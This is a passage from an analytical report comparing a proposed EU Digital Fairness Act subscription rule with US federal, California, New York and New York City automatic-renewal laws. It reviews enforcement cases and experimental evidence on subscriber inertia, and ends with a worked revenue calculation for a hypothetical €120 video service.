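| Free trial becomes paid without further consent | Active acceptance at the end of the trial | Whether a confusing request produced real agreement |
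| Renewal reminder switched off by default | Reminder before automatic renewal | Timing, and how to treat monthly plans |
| Cancellation link several menus deep | Termination button | Where the button must appear |
| Declining Prime means refusing "free shipping" | Blacklist entry on shaming | Probably little |
| Price and renewal terms low on a phone screen | Blacklist entry on prominence | How prominent is enough |
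| Three more pages after "End membership" | Blacklist entry on disproportionate steps | How many steps are necessary |
| A new name for the cancel button on each page | Blacklist entry on ambiguous wording | Whether the names would confuse people |
| Repeated warnings about lost benefits | Blacklist entry on persistent requests | When information becomes pressure |

Article 20's requirement of active acceptance would make the greatest difference. The FTC spent more than two years trying to show that people had joined Prime without knowing it. Under Article 20, a shopper who pressed the orange button by mistake and then did nothing would owe nothing when the trial ended, and nobody would have to prove that the page was misleading. The rule would not help someone whom Amazon signed up for a paid membership without a trial. Amazon could also ask for the confirmation during a later purchase,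 with another orange button about free shipping, and it would again be disputed whether the shopper had knowingly consented.

The breach the American court established has no clear equivalent in the DFA's subscription rules. The EU's existing rule depends on what the customer sees directly before ordering, not on when the trader took the card details. The European rule is more practical for a shop that keeps millions of cards on file, and it gives customers the information when they are most likely to need it.

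A long cancellation process would remain the hardest to judge. Authorities would have to decide whether each page was reasonably necessary, much as an American jury would have to decide whether the process was simple. But they could use Amazon as evidence, because since 2022 it has let European customers cancel Prime in two clicks, even though the membership combines delivery, films, music and games. A company with a simpler service would find it hard to justify requiring six clicks.

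## State subscription laws in California and New York

California and New York laws specify what a business must do in more detail than ROSCA does. They protect customers in the state even if the business is based elsewhere. They have mattered more since a court struck down the FTC's click-to-cancel rule, although the agency restarted its rulemaking in 2026, according to Loeb & Loeb's *NYC's New Click‑to‑Cancel Rule* (2026).

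### California's Automatic Renewal Law

A 2017 California act let people who subscribed online also cancel online, and a 2021 act added renewal notices, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The latest amendment to the state's subscription law, Assembly Bill 2863, covers contracts signed or renewed after 1 July 2025. It sets no number of clicks for cancelling, although the Los Angeles Times (2024) described it as a right to unsubscribe with one click.

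A business must now obtain the customer's "express affirmative consent" to the renewal terms as well as consent to the contract that contains them. The law firm Benesch notes that the earlier version required only "affirmative consent", though prosecutors had long argued that this already meant a checkbox or something similar. The business must keep proof of consent for three years or until one year after the contract ends, whichever is later. But the customer can give this consent before a free trial starts, and the business can then charge them when the trial ends if they do nothing.

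People who subscribed online must be able to cancel entirely online, without steps that obstruct or delay them. The business can provide either a prominent link or button, which may be inside the customer's account, or a ready-made email that the customer can send without adding any information. It may ask account holders to log in, but must let anyone who can't or won't log in cancel offline.

Businesses may make retention offers, but while an offer is on the screen, they must keep a prominent "click to cancel" button, or one with similar wording, close beside it. On the phone, the agent must first tell the customer that they can complete the cancellation at any time by saying they want to cancel.

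California also requires businesses to send subscribers, including those on monthly plans, an annual reminder of what the subscription is for, how much it costs, how often they are charged and how to cancel. The FTC dropped a similar requirement from its 2024 rule. The state also requires businesses to tell customers about a price change 7 to 30 days beforehand and explain how to cancel.

Two more notices depend on the length of the trial or contract:

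- **Trials:** if a free trial or a discounted price lasts more than 31 days, the business must send a notice 3 to 21 days before it ends.
- **Annual terms:** if the first term lasts a year or longer, the business must send a notice 15 to 45 days before the contract renews.

The statute sets the trial threshold at more than 31 days, although *Strict to Stricter*, a law firm's post on the 2021 act in Advertising Law Updates, gives it as "31 days or more".

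### New York's law since November 2025

New York's governor signed the latest amendments to the state's automatic renewal law on 9 May 2025 as part of a budget bill (Kelley Drye, *NY Quietly Amends Automatic Renewal Law*, 2025). They took effect on 5 November 2025, according to the law firm Hudson Cook (2025). The current text of the law, section 527-a of the General Business Law, is in the New York State Senate's *Unlawful practices*.

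New York requires affirmative consent to the agreement that contains the renewal terms. Unlike California, it does not require separate express consent to those terms. New York is stricter about timing, because the business must show the terms before it asks for consent or billing information. This timing rule is close to the ROSCA duty that Amazon broke.

In New York, cancelling must be as easy as consenting and possible through the same medium. If a business takes sign-ups through several channels, it must accept cancellations through all of them. Someone who signed up in person must also be able to cancel online or by phone. California's rule is more specific about what an online cancellation method looks like. Because New York's rule compares cancelling with signing up, customers can argue against a long sequence of screens even if each one has a working button.

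A New York business may offer a discount or explain the effects of cancelling, as long as it doesn't obstruct or unreasonably delay the cancellation. Unlike California, New York doesn't require a cancel button beside the offer. California's rule is easier to check, because a screenshot shows whether the button is there.

New York has no general requirement for annual reminders, so someone on a €10 monthly plan could pay for years without receiving one. However, businesses must notify subscribers of any material change, including a price increase, at least five business days and at most 30 days beforehand.

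New York goes further than California on price increases. The business must either get the customer's consent to the higher price or give them at least 14 days after the charge to cancel and get a refund for the unused time. If the video service raised its annual price to €150 at renewal and relied on the second option, a customer who cancelled ten days after the charge would get back about €146. The rule probably doesn't help customers at the end of a free trial, since they already agreed to the €120 price at sign-up.

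New York requires the trial notice if a free trial lasts more than a month. The business must send it 3 to 21 days before the last day to cancel without being charged. Unlike California's law, New York's does not expressly extend this notice to discounted prices, so a two-month trial for €1 would require a notice in California but perhaps not in New York.

New York requires a renewal notice for contracts with an initial paid term of at least a year that renew for at least six months. A plan that runs for a year and then continues month by month would therefore need a notice in California but not in New York. New York's notice is due 15 to 45 days before the cancellation deadline, whereas California counts back from the renewal date. New York's rule is better if a contract has an early deadline, because the notice has to arrive while the customer can still cancel.

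### New York City's additional rule

New York City's click-to-cancel rule took effect on 1 October 2026. *Click-to-cancel rule for subscriptions takes effect today in New York City* (Spangler, 2026) reports that it covers any business with a customer in the city, wherever the business is based. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption* (2026) describes it as consistent with state law except on fines, refunds and ways to cancel. A gym that signs people up at the front desk must let them cancel online and can no longer offer only a phone number.

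The streaming industry and others feared that the draft would ban retention offers. The department reworded it to make clear that, as under state law, an offer is unlawful only if it hinders cancellation.

The city's refund rule is probably its most useful addition. A business that breaks the rule owes the customer whatever it charged after their first attempt to cancel. If the video service's customer tried to cancel on day 370 but could not find a working button, the service would owe them the full €120 it charged on day 380, provided they could show that they had tried.

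### Who can sue, and what recent cases produced

In California, the attorney general and local prosecutors can seek civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation under the state's general laws on unfair competition and false advertising. The renewal law does not give customers a right to sue, but those who have lost money can sue under the state's broader consumer laws. The law firm Fenwick reports that consumers increasingly cite the renewal law in class actions.

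HelloFresh, a German meal-kit subscription company, agreed in August 2025 to pay $7.5 million without admitting liability. Prosecutors alleged that it had not properly disclosed its terms, obtained consent or offered an easy way to cancel. The Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office's *HelloFresh to Pay $7.5 Million for Deceptive Subscription Practices* (2025) lists $6.38 million in penalties, $120,000 in investigation costs and $1 million for customers. Customers therefore received only about 13% of the payment, though the penalties may deter other companies.

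Private cases can return more of the money to customers. ExpressVPN, which sells private internet connections, agreed to a $3.9 million settlement covering Californians who paid for renewing subscriptions between 2022 and 2025. They could claim up to twice what their subscription cost (Gendron, 2026, *California ExpressVPN subscribers could claim up to two times their subscription costs*). Google and YouTube proposed to pay $7.5 million over YouTube TV renewals between 2017 and 2021, but deny the allegations (Subscription Insider, 2026, *YouTube TV Reaches Proposed $7.5 Million Automatic Renewal Settlement*). Those subscriptions predate the 2025 amendments by years, so the case does not show how courts will apply the new consent and retention rules.

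New York's attorney general can ask a court for an injunction and refunds without proving that anyone was harmed. The penalties in section 527-a are small:

| Type of breach | Single violation | Several violations from one act |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Up to $100 | Up to $500 |
| Knowing | Up to $500 | Up to $1,000 |

If a court treated one badly designed page as one act, a business that knowingly broke the law might pay only $1,000, even if thousands of customers were affected. A business is not liable if it proves that it made an honest mistake despite reasonable precautions. New York City's fines are higher, at $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each later one.

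The attorney general can get around the low penalties by also relying on other laws. In July 2026 the gift retailer 1-800-Flowers agreed to pay $375,000, plus refunds, over a free-shipping membership that renewed every year. According to Subscription Insider, the legal bases included ROSCA and New York's general ban on deceptive practices, as well as section 527-a. One offer promised a year of free shipping "for $5.00 more". The $5 was only the difference between the membership price and a service charge on the order, and the offer did not prominently show the full price or the renewal.

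The company also failed to notify members before renewal, Newsday reports. Many people paid for a membership they had never used, according to State AG Report's *Attorney General James Prunes 1-800-Flowers Over Alleged Auto-Renewal Tricks*. The membership cost $14.99 to $29.99 a year, so few of them would have found it worth suing alone, but customers had filed a proposed class action over it in January 2025 (Edwards, 2025).

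In an earlier New York case, the gym company Equinox agreed in May 2025 to pay $600,000 after complaints that some members had to visit a gym to cancel, according to Olshan's *Equinox Settles New York Attorney General Claims Alleging Non-Complaint Subscription Cancellations*.

### The €120 subscription in both states

The video service's 14-day trial is too short to trigger the trial notice in either state. If the service disclosed its terms and obtained valid consent on day one, it could charge €120 on day 15 without a reminder. Amazon's 30-day Prime trial would normally be too short as well. A business can avoid the notice by keeping its free trials to a month, and many of the trials people are likely to forget are no longer than that.

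The thresholds make some sense, because people are more likely to remember a trial they started two weeks ago. But a customer who forgets a 14-day trial loses the same €120 as one who forgets a 60-day trial. As commentators describe it, Article 20 of the DFA would treat free trials of any length alike.

The table assumes that the service follows the law and lets customers stop the renewal until the day before it happens.

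| Situation | California | New York | DFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer ignores the end of a 14-day free trial | Owes €120, no notice due | Owes €120, no notice due | Owes nothing |
| Customer ignores the end of a 60-day free trial | Owes €120 after one notice | Owes €120 after one notice | Owes nothing |
| Notice before the second €120 | Between days 335 and 365 | Between days 334 and 364 | Required, timing unclear |
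| Customer ignores the renewal notice | Owes another €120 | Owes another €120 | Owes another €120 |

A trader in California could try to avoid sending the renewal notice by arguing that the contract's "initial term" was the 14-day trial, not the year that followed. The argument would be weak, since the first paid term lasts a year, but New York's law rules it out by referring to the initial *paid* term. The DFA could use the same wording.

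If the service sent no renewal notice, it would break both states' laws, but neither state gives the customer an automatic refund like the one in France. Both states treat goods sent without valid consent as a gift, which could help a meal-kit customer but not a film subscriber.

The service would also have to change its seven-click cancellation process. In California it could keep the login, but the compulsory survey would probably be an unlawful delay, and the half-price offer would need a cancel button beside it so that the customer could cancel without going on to the pause offer. New York would allow the offers if they did not obstruct the customer, but seven clicks would be difficult to defend if signing up took two clicks.

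### Why national sellers look to the strictest state

About half the states have similar laws, according to Mondaq (2026), and Kelley Drye's *Summer 2026 Autorenewal Roundup* (2026) describes a "growing patchwork". A company with a separate sign-up page, reminder schedule and cancellation process for each state would have to keep them all up to date and work out which applied when a customer moved. Using one process that satisfies the strictest rules is often cheaper. Advertising Law Updates wrote of the 2021 amendments that California was "effectively setting the standard for national subscription programs".

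That is a lawyer's judgment about the market, and none of these firms gives figures for how many sellers use one process nationwide. Complying with California's law alone would not be enough. Loeb & Loeb advises companies that already do so to check their notice dates for New York City and add an online way to cancel for people who signed up in person.

A company can easily design one notice schedule that meets both states' deadlines. The video service could send its renewal reminder 30 days before the last day to cancel and announce price increases two weeks ahead. Companies have a stronger reason to keep separate processes for cancellation, as Amazon did for Prime in Europe and the US, because they make money from every customer who gives up trying to cancel.

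## What experiments show about automatic renewal

Researchers have tested in two ways whether subscribers stay by choice, which subscriber lists alone do not show. One group randomised a newspaper's trial offers, and another looked at what customers did when their payment cards changed.

### A newspaper that randomised its trial offers

Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026), in *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, worked with a large, unnamed European newspaper. From May to August 2018, the newspaper showed trial offers to readers who had used up their free articles or clicked on one reserved for subscribers. The trial lasted two or four weeks, cost nothing or €0.99, and either turned into a paid subscription or ended automatically. Each reader saw a randomly chosen offer, and prices after the trial were the same for everyone. The researchers excluded one of the eight combinations because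 of a technical fault, leaving 1,389,869 readers.

Readers had to enter payment details for either kind of trial. If the trial was set to end automatically, the newspaper emailed them about five days beforehand with a link that let them continue in one click. This is close to what Article 20 of the DFA would require.

During the trial period, 35% fewer readers took out any subscription when the offer renewed automatically. The researchers calculate that raising the trial price by about €4 would have had a similar effect.

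The result reversed for some months after the trial, when readers who had seen the renewing offer spent 20% to 38% more days subscribed. That lead had disappeared by the end of the first year. Over the trial and the following 20 months, 23% fewer of these readers ever subscribed.

The two-week trial for €0.99 either renewed automatically or ended by itself. Of the 85 people who were still subscribed just after an automatically renewing trial, about half visited the website in the next two weeks, compared with 91% of the 75 people who were subscribed after a trial that ended by itself.

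Miller and colleagues then used a model to estimate how many readers foresee their own inertia. They estimated that 46% of readers are prone to inertia, and that such a reader has an 85% chance each month of failing to cancel an unwanted subscription. At that rate, about one in seven of them would still be paying a year later. But more than 90% of these readers knew they were prone to inertia, which explains why so many refused the renewing trial. Only about 4% of all readers were both prone to inertia and unaware of it, or up to 11% when the researchers defined the sample differently.

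This partly supports the FTC's argument that people who dislike the terms of a trial can refuse it. The unaware readers, who most need protection, are a small group, but they were up to five times as common among those who accepted automatic renewal as among readers in general.

The experiment covers one respected newspaper, and fewer than 0.3% of the readers subscribed during the trial period. Readers could already see some articles free, so they had less to learn from a trial than customers of an unfamiliar service would. Subscribers could cancel only by phone, post, email or a contact page, which probably kept some of them subscribed longer than the DFA's termination button would.

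### What happens when a payment card changes

When a bank replaces a card, a subscription service usually cannot charge the customer again until they enter the new details, so doing nothing ends the subscription instead of renewing it. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) used this in *Selling Subscriptions* to study ten large American services, whose products included entertainment, newspapers, security and retail goods. They followed 635,021 subscriptions in which the customer got a new card 6, 12 or 18 months after signing up.

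The services lost about 2% of their original subscribers in an ordinary month, but about 8% a month for two months around the time of the new card. People do not seem to have simply moved their spending to another card, because the number of grocery payments on the account returned to its old level within a few months.

To estimate how much this inertia adds to sellers' revenue, the researchers compared actual behaviour with a model in which every customer reconsiders the subscription each month. Inertia raises a seller's revenue by an average of 87% if customers stay because they are not paying attention, and by 120% if they stay because cancelling is a chore.

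The effect of inattention varied widely between services. At the service that gained most in the inattention model, customers stayed for 14.2 months, whereas attentive customers would have left after 3.9. At €10 a month, they would have paid €142 instead of €39. At the service that gained least, inattention added only 14% to revenue.

These estimates take the number of sign-ups as given, but in the newspaper experiment automatic renewal discouraged some readers from starting a trial, while keeping more of those who did. In total it brought in only about 2.5 cents more per reader who saw an offer, compared with average revenue of 29 cents, and by month 16 the difference was no longer statistically significant. The 87% therefore measures what sellers earn from the inertia of existing subscribers, and probably overstates what they would lose if silence no longer counted as agreement.

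A new card can also interrupt a subscription that the customer wanted to keep. About 20% of the accounts that stopped paying for at least two months came back within the 25 months of the study. That figure covers all cancellations, including those by people who returned for a new series, so it is only a rough guide to how often subscriptions lapse by mistake.

### Evidence on active acceptance, reminders and the termination button

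The newspaper experiment is the best evidence on Article 20 because it compared the two kinds of trial directly. It also supports Busch's worry about trials that cost €1. Charging €0.99 instead of nothing reduced the number of subscribers during the trial period by only 9% and had no significant effect later. A trader could therefore avoid Article 20 by charging about €1 for a trial, without losing many subscribers.

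The evidence on the renewal notice is weaker, because neither study tested a reminder on its own. Einav and colleagues estimate that sellers would lose 45% to 48% of the extra revenue they get from inertia if customers had to actively choose whether to renew every six months. The DFA would require only a message at renewal, which for an annual plan would come once a year, so it would very likely reduce that revenue by less.

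Einav and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by the Danish competition and consumer authority, which found that subscribers whose payment fails are 70% more likely to cancel. This suggests that Europeans behave much like the Americans in the card data. But a failed payment ends the subscription unless the customer acts, so this finding too is better evidence for requiring an active choice than for sending a reminder.

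Whether a reminder would help more than a termination button depends on why people stay subscribed. Einav and colleagues cannot separate inattention from the trouble of cancelling, though they think inattention matters more. The newspaper results also suggest that inattention matters more. In Miller and colleagues' main model, the trouble of cancelling was equivalent to only about 22 cents, even though the newspaper had no simple way to cancel online. The button should therefore help most at companies that obstruct people who have already decided to leave.

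Trial length may also matter. *Automatic Renewal Trials and Rationally Inattentive Customer* (2025) presents a theory that sellers choose the length of a trial mainly to influence how much attention customers pay. In the newspaper experiment, a four-week trial brought in about 5% more subscribers during the trial period than a two-week trial, but the difference could be due to chance. Article 20 would apply to free trials of any length, so it does not depend on this theory.

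Domínguez de Olazábal reports an estimate of €13.7 billion from the Commission's impact assessment, but it covers all the Act's measures together, so it does not resolve any of these questions.

### A calculation for 1,000 trial users

Of the 182 newspaper readers who took a two-week trial for €0.99 with automatic renewal, 85 (47%) were subscribed just after it ended. When the trial ended by itself, 75 of 475 (16%) were. Suppose 1,000 people take the video service's 14-day trial and subscribe at these same rates, with a first charge of €120. A payment counts as unwanted here if the customer did not open the service in the two weeks after the trial.

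The last column accounts for the fact that more people accept a trial if it becomes a paid contract only when they agree. The newspaper showed each of the two offers to about 211,000 readers, and 2.6 times as many accepted the one that ended automatically.

| | Silence counts as agreement | Active acceptance, same number of trials | Active acceptance, more trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial users | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,610 |
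| Paying customers | 467 | 158 | 412 |
| Revenue | €56,000 | €19,000 | €49,400 |
| Customers who pay but don't open the service | 236 | 15 | 38 |
| Unwanted payments | €28,300 | €1,800 | €4,600 |

If the number of trials stays the same, the service loses about €37,000, or two thirds of its revenue. More than 70% of the lost revenue came from people who were not using the service. If the number of trials grows as it did at the newspaper, revenue falls by only 12%, while unwanted payments fall by 84%. The service would need about 2,960 trials to earn as much as before.

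The figures in the last column may be too high for a whole market. The newspaper's offer competed with other companies' automatically renewing trials, whereas Article 20 would make every free trial equally safe to accept. People might then try more services, but they have limited time to use them.

The shares also come from small numbers of customers, and the gap between 85 and 75 subscribers could easily be due to chance. Article 20 would not have covered the trial because it cost €0.99, but the technical fault had spoiled the free two-week version. A charge of €120 would be harder to overlook than the newspaper's first charge of €19.99, so fewer people might pay it by accident.

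The 16% may also be too high. Miller and colleagues report that when they counted only trial customers who stayed as paying subscribers for at least a month, the conversion rate was 13 times as high with automatic renewal. If that ratio held for the video service, active acceptance would leave it with about 36 paying customers per 1,000 trials instead of 158. The newspaper avoided a collapse in revenue partly because many readers later bought one of its other subscriptions. A service with only one plan might not recover as many customers.

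Unwanted payments are also hard to measure. A customer who did not open the service for two weeks may have been on holiday, and one who opened it once may still have regretted paying €120. The difference between 236 people and 15 is probably too large for such cases to reverse.

### Lapses, fewer trials and higher prices

Active acceptance would end some subscriptions that people wanted. With 1,000 trials in each case, 231 people pay for the service and open it when silence counts as agreement, compared with 143 under active acceptance. Some of the other 88 would decline to pay €120 if asked, while others would miss the message.

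A customer whose newspaper or film subscription lapses unintentionally after a trial can sign up again, but an alarm company's customer might not notice the lapse until the alarm fails to go off. Traders could reduce this risk by sending several reminders and keeping the account open free of charge for a few days after the trial.

Einav and colleagues recognise that automatic renewal is convenient and doubt that customers should have to renew every month. They suggest that digital services might need fresh consent only from people who have not used their accounts for some time, but they had no usage data to test this. The newspaper's figures suggest that such a rule would reach many of the people it is meant to help.

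Cancellation rules involve a similar trade-off. In a comment on Mondaq, people who have advised on such cases and worked as regulators argue that a company's design can reflect business and consumer needs that legitimately conflict.

The experiment does not show whether traders would offer fewer trials, because the newspaper had agreed to run them. EMMA and ENPA (2025), the European associations of magazine and newspaper publishers, asked the Commission not to adopt any general measures that affect their business models, including subscriptions. The revenue at stake at this newspaper was small, but when the researchers simulated choosing the offer that would earn the most from each reader, they assigned automatic renewal to a large majority, compared with only a small minority when the goal was to win as many subscribers as possible. A publisher that cares mostly about revenue therefore has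 a reason to resist Article 20, even if the rule would bring it more subscribers.

Services that depend heavily on customers' inattention would have the strongest reason to withdraw their trials. Customers would lose little if a service that most people want to leave after four months stopped offering a trial. A more worrying case is a good service with high costs and few users, which may need trials to become known and have little money to spare.

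Neither study measured the effect on prices. In the calculation, the video service would have to charge 412 customers €136 a year each to bring in the original €56,000, or 158 customers €355 each. Many customers would refuse to pay €355, so that price is unrealistic. The €136 price, a rise of about €16, is plausible. People who use the service would pay the increase, and they currently benefit from the payments of those who don't use it.

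That would cost attentive customers money, but the present arrangement is hard to defend as a way of keeping prices down, because part of what those customers save probably comes from people who are worse at managing their money. In the American data, people who had used their card for a cash advance showed more inertia. Cash advances are an expensive way to borrow, and economists treat their use as a sign of low financial sophistication.
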